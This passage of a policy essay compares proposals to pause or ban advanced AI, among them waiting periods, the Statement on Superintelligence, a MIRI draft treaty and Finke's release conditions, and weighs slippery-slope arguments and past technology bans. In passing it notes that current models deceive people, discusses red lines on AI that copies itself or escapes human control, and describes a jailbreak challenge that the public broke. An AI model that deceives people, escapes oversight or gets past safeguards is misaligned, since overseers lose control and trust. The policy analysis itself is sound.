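This works more like a short ban than a safety threshold, because unless the agency steps in, the wait ends on a set date even if no one has shown the model is safe. A date is much easier to check than a capability, but someone would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable.

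The waiting period might not delay AI progress by much. Lifland estimates that if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" in which to make AI safer. The waiting period would provide only a fraction of that unless the agency made it much longer, so most of the extra time would have to come from the capability thresholds.

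Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Lifland calculates that keeping the wait at 14 days would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks.

### Why Amodei opposes a general pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects AI to bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

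The worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that China does not join. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as possible.

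Amodei also argues in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time. This is a good argument against pausing too early, and it helps explain why supporters of thresholds want to wait until a dangerous capability is close. It is a weaker argument against pausing now, since researchers could study today's models without building stronger ones.

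Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That is itself an if-then commitment, but he gives no test for whether the condition has been met, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise in time that it had to stop.

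## The case for a ban with written terms for lifting it

Anthropic would keep building AI unless it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 want the opposite default, in which nobody may build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it will be safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the one-sentence statement, which Hardin (2026) quotes in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

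A ban like this can attract people who disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry and Yoshua Bengio both signed, though Fry sees no need for superintelligence and Bengio wants scientists to work out how to advance towards it safely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

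Supporters of written terms think the terms could also help a ban last. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases doesn't have to break the rule or campaign for its repeal, because the conditions for lifting it are already written down. The coalition might still split when those conditions were close to being met, since Fry would have no more reason to want superintelligence than he has now.

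### Who would certify the two conditions

The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met. For the first, someone would have to choose which scientists' views count. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, so excluding interested parties would also exclude much of the expertise.

The condition also requires more than a scientific finding, because whether superintelligence "will be done safely" depends on who builds it and how carefully. A consensus that one laboratory could build it safely would not show that its competitors could. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that the UN's new Independent Scientific Panel on AI set out where scientists agree on red lines. Governments could similarly ask the panel for an opinion on whether the condition has been met, but someone would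 still have to decide how much agreement was enough.

Public support is easier to measure but also easier to misrepresent. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but a person can dislike unregulated development and still want the United States to build superintelligence first. A government that wanted to lift the ban could misread a poll in the same way to claim public support for lifting it. The poll also covered only one country, and the statement doesn't specify whose public has to agree.

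Finally, the ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so governments could keep it even after both had been met. This helps protect against a false consensus, but it weakens the promise to signatories who hope to see superintelligence one day.

### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show what such a prohibition could look like as a treaty. They work at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and expect that a halt might have to last for decades.

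The proposed treaty would limit computing power as a substitute for limiting what AI systems can do, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only training methods on an approved list for them. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could give existing models up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training.

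The main limit is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using such models, but training a new one on that scale would require an exemption, which the treaty's technical body could grant for uses such as medical technology.

Governments would make the limit enforceable by moving every cluster of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent in other AI chips, into monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not easily train a forbidden model.

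The treaty would also restrict research into better general training methods, into training spread across many sites, and into more efficient AI chips, because a compute limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. This goes further than ControlAI's British bill, which places no restrictions on chipmakers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would still allow work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars.

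They know that no government is ready to sign this, so they sketch six stages that could lead to it:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure channels between officials, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems, and warn each other of large training runs.
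3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and on problems such as misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The ban starts only at the fourth stage, which is in tension with their warning that governments need to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They also give no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth, when the ban would end.

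Elsewhere they suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. Experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. There would have to be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

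The treaty's articles contain none of these conditions. They set no end date and provide for a review conference every three years. Any loosening would need the agreement of both the United States and China, at first the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. Legally, then, the treaty is an outright ban with a procedure for amending it. Either government could keep the ban in place after every condition had been met, and the two could agree to drop it before any had been, without a vote by anyone else. Scher and colleagues think the need for consensus would protect the treaty from short-term pressure, but it would do so only as long as at least one of the two governments wanted the ban.

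A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would make most governments reluctant to leave, but might also stop them from joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that heavy penalties did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

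### What a good release condition would look like

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, studies how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement. An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member wants to leave before it has. Finke wants terms that make the first more likely and the second less likely.

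Finke judges conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies with money at stake are trying to satisfy it. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves a government that changes its mind about AI, which matters because a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Precedent is whether similar terms have worked in earlier treaties. Assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

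Finke grades seven approaches on these criteria:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
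| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, from cyberattacks to mass unemployment. It is the only approach with high accuracy, because no other is based directly on whether people can handle the danger. It is also the hardest to write down. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. The council could instead publish a list of research problems that developers must solve before the ban is lifted, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke sketches several candidates, including AI with mathematically proven safety properties, but doesn't recommend any of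 them.

A clean safety record is easier to check but could mislead, because people would only be using weaker systems under a cap, and years without an accident would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. The grade for verifiability also seems too high, since Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident.

An agreement that prohibitionists write without terms for ending it could still end, but under vaguer rules that leave more room for dispute. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to any treaty can end it if they all consent. A party can also try to leave by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

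### Terms that nobody has written yet

History offers little guidance on writing such terms. Finke surveyed the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria that would end the treaty altogether once met. Instead, they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The absence of such criteria doesn't show that they fail. The bans on commercial whaling and on mining in Antarctica, which Finke does not cover, are closer precedents.

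Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI that escapes human control, and the member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

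Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which countries that were not yet ready to commit to particular measures agreed to study the problem first. Finke changes the order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. The limits would apply from the first day, with only the conditions for relaxing them left until later.

Leaving the terms to be drafted later is sensible given how little anyone knows about controlling superintelligence, but it gives up much of what made written terms attractive. A government joining Finke's agreement would know who would draft the terms and when, but not what they would require. The draft treaty has a similar gap, since its conditions are suggestions outside the articles, and the Statement on Superintelligence has two phrases that nobody has defined. Supporters of this view have so far designed procedures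 for ending a ban, but none has written a test that a developer could pass or fail.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, rather than the twelve in the draft treaty. The shorter period is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time its rival was ready.

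Four months' notice is short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. It also leaves the remaining members little time to respond. A cap on training runs does not stop anyone from building data centres, so a large member could prepare during the notice period and start a forbidden run the day it ended. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

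### Whether the ban lapses or stays when nobody agrees

The most important term may be the one that determines what happens when the members cannot agree. Finke does not spell this out, but an agreement that "should end after 5 years" presumably lapses unless its members act, whereas the MIRI draft stays in force unless its Executive Council acts.

Suppose an agreement among 33 countries, the 32 NATO members and China, requires every decision to be unanimous, and each government independently has a 97% chance of voting for what most of the others want. The chance that all 33 agree is 0.97<sup>33</sup>, or about 37%. There is then about a 63% chance that the default takes effect against the wishes of nearly every government, either ending a ban they want to keep or continuing one after they think superintelligence has become safe. Real governments influence one another, so the numbers are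 only illustrative, but when agreement is hard to reach, the default usually takes effect.

If building superintelligence too early could kill everyone, ending the ban too soon is a worse mistake than keeping it too long, so the ban should stay by default. An expiry date also lets developers prepare for the ban's end. Finke warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last years getting ready to expand, and that everyone who wanted to influence the renewal would know exactly when to try.

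More governments might join and obey a ban if it can lapse. A country that expects AI to make it much richer may accept five years of restraint but refuse a commitment that a rival could prolong forever. A temporary agreement can also become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, has expired. The two countries used its single five-year extension, and Russia suspended its participation before that ran out.

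Having a ban continue by default does not protect it if any one member can end it for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was set to continue past its minimum term unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end it for all members. Japan gave that notice in 1934.

### Red lines and shared thresholds

The Global Call for AI Red Lines also combines bans with conditions, though less explicitly. It asks governments to agree on red lines and to make all developers of advanced AI "accountable to shared thresholds". The campaign wants these to build on the companies' own safety frameworks. Those frameworks define critical capabilities in different ways, and the campaign thinks governments should harmonise and strengthen them.

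A shared threshold could mark where a ban begins, for instance by setting the level of hacking ability at which nobody may release a system. This would make a ban firmer, because every company would have to stop at the same point. Or it could state which safeguards allow a developer to go past that point, which would make it a release condition. The campaign also cites AI companies' pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". If governments copied that wording into a treaty, a developer with adequate safeguards could cross the red line. An international body might judge the safeguards more strictly than the companies do, but the rule would no longer meet the campaign's definition of a red line, which requires that something be forbidden "under any circumstances".

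The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, called for red lines in a 2024 statement from Beijing. One of them would restrict AI systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight, so it too depends on a condition. The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London, brought 76 experts from 16 countries into the campaign's discussions. According to the Global Call, all its workshops independently arrived at the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, but agreeing on how capable a system must be before it is forbidden could take much longer than agreeing on the areas of concern.

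The campaign wanted an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, that a UN meeting in Geneva would define them in July, and that by December either the General Assembly or a group of willing states would open negotiations on a treaty.

With less than a month to go, governments have not reached that agreement. Dawn's *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Geneva, called for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" and for a ban on autonomous weapons. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month 22 leaders, including those of Germany,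 Canada and Australia, proposed that countries explore a UN institution to set standards and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Under the proposal, crossing a threshold would not trigger a ban. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the proposal is not binding, specifies no thresholds, and was not signed by the United States, China, Britain or France.

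Three days after the leaders' proposal, the two organisations that run the Global Call joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement. In late November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they finish on time, the framework will come almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

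### Meeting the letter of the terms

When the terms for lifting a ban are written down, companies know exactly what they need to achieve, and they may achieve it without making AI safe. Finke expects businesses with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the ban, regardless of what the condition was meant to ensure.

One of Finke's examples shows how this could happen. Researchers paid testers to spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, though many had succeeded on some. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had beaten all ten. If a treaty had required a system to withstand 3,000 hours of expert attack by that measure, this system would have met the condition even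 though members of the public soon broke it.

The Statement's conditions would be open to other kinds of pressure. Companies could fund sympathetic research or advertise the benefits of superintelligence until the polls improved. People who wanted to keep the ban could cheat too. Finke points out that they could cause an AI incident if the condition were a period without any, and that if the condition required a global project that included a particular country, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

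Outright bans also attract lobbying. Companies can press for repeal, for a narrower definition of superintelligence or, under ControlAI's draft, for lenient tests. A written condition at least gives the public a standard for judging a company's evidence. If the condition accurately measures safety, it also gives companies a selfish reason to do the safety research, since that is the easiest way to meet it. Requiring several kinds of evidence would make the terms harder to game, and Finke does not consider any of the suggested research milestones sufficient alone.

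Lobbying is a bigger problem for Finke's own recommendation, because the conditions would not exist at the start and companies would have five years to influence the organisation writing them. The governments would still have to approve its proposals, which guards against terms that are too lax. But if the agreement lapses when they fail to agree, a company that wants the limits gone only needs to persuade one government to reject both the conditions and the extension. If the ban stayed in place by default, the company would have to persuade all the governments to lift it.

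## Whether adopting a threshold weakens a ban

Companies will lobby against any limit that costs them enough money. Prohibitionists fear that a safety threshold makes the lobbying easier, even if it stands beside a ban and leaves the ban's wording alone. Their reasoning, the displacement argument, has four premises:

1. A threshold opens a lawful route to a dangerous capability, or to something close to it.
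2. Companies, testers and officials come to depend on that route for their income or their work.
3. The public dispute moves from whether anyone should build the system to how much safety is enough.
4. Loosening a threshold a little costs less, politically, than repealing a ban.

If all four are true, a series of small changes can undo a ban that legislators would never have voted to repeal. Suppose a government bans AI that can copy itself to other computers, but licenses systems that can do every step except the last. Developers build products on those systems and hire people to deal with the licensing office. After a few years, they ask the office, which has already approved all the other steps, to permit the last one.

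### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on the battlefield, although they had no detailed agreement against it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains that "no gas" was almost the only rule both sides could settle on without talking. They could have allowed gas against soldiers only, or by defenders only, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have made sense. But "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Each side would have had to guess the other's answers, and a wrong guess might have left them with no limit at all.

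Schelling thinks the only natural limit on using nuclear weapons is to use none, because they come in an almost continuous range of sizes. Each side relies on the other to respect that limit, even though the explosion from a small nuclear weapon may be no different from that of other artillery. A side that breaks the limit can't be sure the two will find a new one in time.

This supports the premise that a threshold changes the dispute. Once a law allows some self-copying under supervision, people have to argue about how much supervision to require, and no level is an obvious place to stop.

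However, Schelling was writing mainly about enemies who could not negotiate. He thought conspicuous lines also matter in open bargaining, but governments that can write a treaty can agree on a number and point to it afterwards. Even an arbitrary line can hold if everybody knows where it is. One of Schelling's examples is the 38th parallel, which became a focus for the stalemate in Korea. A ban on superintelligence is also less simple than "no gas", because AI systems become more capable by degrees and the proposed definitions differ on which systems are forbidden.

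Vague wording accounts for some of what prohibitionists dislike about thresholds. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive carefully. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, and people are more likely to comply with a rule because it costs them less to find out what it requires.

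A requirement for "adequate safeguards" is a standard, and officials decide how strict it is in each new case, so companies get repeated chances to argue for a looser reading. A ban on AI that could overpower the state is also a standard and gives companies the same chances. A threshold written as a precise rule, such as a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, may therefore be harder to erode than a vague ban.

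### How one step can make the next one cheaper

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. A sensible line between the two decisions prevents this only if other voters, judges and legislators will actually draw it.

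Volokh's main example is a gun register that might lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible. With a register, the government would know whose homes to search, which would make confiscation easier. The register could also give the police legal grounds for the searches.

To run an AI threshold, a government has to hire testers, write procedures and set up a licensing office, which together are a close counterpart to the register. If legislators later consider allowing a capability they have banned, they only have to add it to the list of things the office can approve, rather than create an office first or let companies go ahead unsupervised.

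Some of the routes that Volokh doubts in the case of guns look more plausible for AI. One is a change in political power. A burdensome gun register might deter buyers, leaving fewer voters to defend gun ownership. With AI, the change would come through money, since licensed companies would earn revenue from systems close to the banned ones and could spend it on lobbying. Another route is that people ignore changes too small to be worth a fight. If a government raised a compute limit by 10% a year, few people would protest in any one year, but the limit would more than double in eight years.

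A threshold can also be a compromise that few people like for its own sake. A legislator might want a complete ban most, but prefer open competition to a market reserved for three licensed companies. Once the first three licences exist and a ban is out of reach, she will vote to issue more. Volokh calls preferences like hers multi-peaked, because she likes both extremes better than the middle. He thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely if everyone were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics, and had a single favourite option, liking others less the further they were from it.

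Economists have another explanation for why governments give way. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once houses exist, defending them becomes the best policy. Unless a law forbids building there, people who foresee this will build houses, and army engineers will then build dams to protect them.

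A threshold could have the same effect. A company can lawfully spend billions bringing a model to just below the line. If its safeguards aren't ready by then, the government has to choose between stopping a project that many jobs depend on and loosening the safeguard condition. A company that expects the government to loosen the condition has less reason to get the safeguards ready. ControlAI's British bill, which forbids developers to improve certain precursor skills, is more like a law against building on the flood plain.

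But Kydland and Prescott also give an example that supports writing down the conditions for lifting a ban. Once somebody has invented something, the efficient policy is to refuse a patent and let everyone use it. If inventors expected that, they would invest less in inventing. In the same way, developers will spend less on learning to control AI if they expect the government to keep a ban in place after they have met its conditions. A government therefore has to promise credibly both that it won't lift the ban early and that it will lift it when the conditions are met.

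### Whether the point at which a ban gives way is arbitrary

Philosophers have had a similar argument about moral duties. Some think it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible to save enough lives. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this position, and Alexander (2000) attacks it in *Deontology at the Threshold*. The objection, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, is that it is unclear why the duty should give way at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred or two thousand.

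Alexander also points out that if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to put one more person in danger, because that would make it permissible to kill an innocent person and save all the rest. An escape clause that frees a company once its competitors become dangerous enough has a similar flaw. If the competitors were just short of that point, the company would benefit if they became slightly more reckless.

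*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that the more stringent obligation wins both below and above the threshold. On this view, the threshold follows from how duties always compete, rather than being added to rescue the theory from awkward cases. Cook, in a thesis defending this kind of theory, denies that there must be an exact point at which a wrong act becomes right. Cook adds that breaking the duty remains wrong in one respect even when it is the right choice overall.

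Cook's answer may work for moral duties, but a law needs a tipping point because an official must either grant or refuse a licence. Many laws contain numbers that could have been slightly different, such as the voting age, and they work well enough. The arbitrariness matters mainly because lobbyists can use it to argue for a higher limit. Someone who defends a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations will struggle to explain what is wrong with 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

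Most people who want to ban superintelligence argue from the risk of extinction, so they should be able to say how small that risk would have to become before they changed their minds. An absolutist, who would forbid the capability whatever the consequences, does not have to answer this question.

### Small steps against a single repeal

Invented numbers make it easier to examine the premise that small steps take less money and goodwill than repeal. Suppose companies campaign against a ban as soon as they would gain more from ending it than the campaign would take in money and goodwill. Repeal takes 100 units. The benefit the ban denies them is worth 40 units today and grows by 25% a year, so after *t* years it is worth 40 × 1.25<sup>*t*</sup>.

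| Years from now | Whole benefit | One fifth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 122.1 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 152.6 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 372.5 | 74.5 |
| 11 | 465.7 | 93.1 |

Repealing the ban first becomes worth the cost to companies in year 5. If a threshold lets them undo the ban in five steps, each costing 15 and providing a fifth of the benefit, a step becomes worth its cost in year 3. The companies can take all five steps that year for a total of 75, ending the ban two years earlier than repeal would.

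If a step costs 30, it is not worth taking until year 6. The companies would do better to get the whole ban repealed in year 5, as they would have done without the threshold, so the threshold does not weaken the ban any sooner.

Adopting a threshold weakens a ban only if loosening the threshold in steps takes less political effort in total than repealing the ban outright. It probably does if a minister can take each step by regulation with little public attention. It may not if every step needs its own vote in the legislature and opponents contest each one. People who want a threshold to last should make even small changes to it difficult.

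### When a concession protects the rest of the ban

With the same numbers, a concession can also make the core of a ban last longer. Suppose that lawmakers exempt the less dangerous uses from the start, that these provide 80% of the benefit, and that repealing the rest of the ban would cost 85. The benefit of the uses still banned is only 8 today and first exceeds the cost of repeal in year 11, so the core of the ban lasts six years longer than the full ban would have.

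The concession makes the core slightly easier to repeal but removes most of the reason to repeal it. In this example, it would shorten the core's life only if the effort needed to repeal it fell below about 20. The growth rate of the remaining benefit matters more. At 50% a year instead of 25%, repeal would become worthwhile in year 6, and most of the extra time would be lost. That could easily happen with AI, because the most capable systems may also rise fastest in value.

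Volokh recognises that a first step can make the next one less likely. A gun register might prompt gun owners to organise, or work so badly that voters lose faith in gun control. He also notes that refusing a modest step can cause a backlash that brings about the outcome the refusal was meant to prevent. A ban on superintelligence broad enough to cover current products would run that risk.

Fear of a slippery slope can lead people to block a good measure because of what might follow. Volokh suggests that firm outer limits can help, since voters who know that a constitution protects the core of a right can accept a small restriction on it with less worry. Similarly, prohibitionists might accept thresholds for weaker systems more readily if a ban on superintelligence were already law and very hard to amend. The bill from Sanders and Casar has roughly this structure, though an ordinary act of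 Congress could undo both the ban and the thresholds.

Some of those who depend on a threshold would not want it loosened. Inspectors would lose their jobs if the government dropped the rule, and a company that has paid for expensive safeguards would like its competitors to pay for them too. Testers who evaluate licensed systems could also look for breaches of the ban, which is nobody's job under most of the absolute prohibitions in Schwab and colleagues' survey.

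### Did work on thresholds crowd out calls for a ban?

Volokh wanted to include real examples of slippery slopes in his article but found it very hard to show that one legal change had caused another. AI safety researchers had the same difficulty in 2026, when they argued about whether their own work on if-then commitments had held back direct limits on AI.

The argument reopened after Anthropic dropped its apparent promise to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that hosts much of the field's online discussion, traced the trouble to a choice the field made in about 2023. He and others had wanted to tell governments that AI was already advancing too fast and ask them to limit the computing power companies could use for training. Others thought it was too early for that and preferred to work on capability tests and if-then commitments. Habryka roughly estimates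 that 60% of the field's talent and funding went into such plans.

He thinks this was a mistake. A limit on training compute does not require elaborate tests, and he believes politicians have been more willing to consider direct regulation than conditional rules. The commitments may also have quietened people who would otherwise have objected. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who feared for humanity's survival saw the commitments as a compromise that made it acceptable for developers to proceed for the time being. Anthropic kept developing more capable models and later withdrew its side of the compromise.

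Karnofsky agreed that governments had shown far less will to slow AI down than he had hoped, but he considered this even worse news for people who wanted an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, only in making the developers of large models report on them. If governments were never going to adopt direct limits, the work on thresholds did not displace any. Some people had also seen the commitments as a route to stronger limits. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought in 2024 that they might be "baby steps" towards an international agreement, but he no longer finds that plausible.

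Other researchers disputed how much talent had moved. Many people had kept working on technical ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A member of METR's staff said only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant recognised about half the names on METR's staff list from years in the field. They thought most of those people would otherwise have been working on a related project.

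Even if Habryka is right about the 60%, a campaign with more people and money might still not have won a ban. Events since the exchange began partly support each side. The British and American bills of September 2026 show that some politicians are willing to propose direct limits, which Karnofsky had seen almost no sign of. But three years of conditional policies had not stopped them from doing so, and Sanders's office even cited the companies' promises to pause when it argued for a ban.

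The bills might still have come sooner if more people had worked for them. Habryka did not think a short pause in the past few years would have achieved much by itself, but he would have supported one, mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. This is the kind of slippery slope Volokh describes, but towards restriction. Habryka would have liked to halt progress at about the level he expects AI to reach in early 2027, a date earlier than he had predicted two years before. If his forecast is right, a campaign that got going only in 2026 started very late.

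## Technology bans that gave way to thresholds

AI's history is too short to show whether adopting conditions weakens a ban. Virginia has replaced a near-ban on police face recognition with a set of conditions, but that rule covered a use of AI rather than a capability, and the most ambitious bans on AI capabilities are still proposals. Older technologies have longer records. Lawmakers, regulators or scientists once banned cancer-causing food additives, certain genetic experiments, civil supersonic flight over the United States, and research on human embryos more than 14 days old. In each case, people have since replaced at least part of the ban with conditions or are now trying to.

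### Cancer-causing food additives

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a new food additive was safe before selling it. Representative James Delaney of New York secured a clause under which no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The Delaney Clause made no exception for tiny doses or useful products. In 1960 Congress put a similar clause into the law on colour additives.

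The rule was so strict because scientists knew so little. In testimony quoted by Judge Stephen Williams in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress that nobody could say how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised that if scientists ever found a sound basis for safe doses, his department would ask Congress for the power to set them. Flemming had in mind something like a condition for relaxing the ban, but Congress left it out of the law and kept the decision for itself.

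Better chemistry then made the rule harder to apply. In the 1950s chemists could typically measure a residue down to about one part per million. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, so food that had once tested clean no longer did. Congress had already faced this problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. In 1962 it exempted carcinogens in animal feed as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat, an exception quoted in Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985). What counted as no residue therefore depended on how sensitive the test was. In the early 1970s more sensitive tests found DES in the livers of treated cattle, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval in 1979. For other livestock drugs, the agency eventually counted a residue as zero if it added no more than a one-in-a-million lifetime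 risk of cancer.

Public demand for a product could defeat the ban more directly. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats, the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Evidence supporting that decision came much later, when research showed that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people. Congress dropped the label in 2000.

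In 1986 the FDA tried to give itself a general exception. Its tests had shown that two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists then estimated that a user's lifetime risk of cancer was at worst one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The agency approved both, relying on an old legal doctrine that trivial matters can be disregarded, and announced that any risk below one in a million would qualify for the same treatment. The consumer group Public Citizen then sued the agency.

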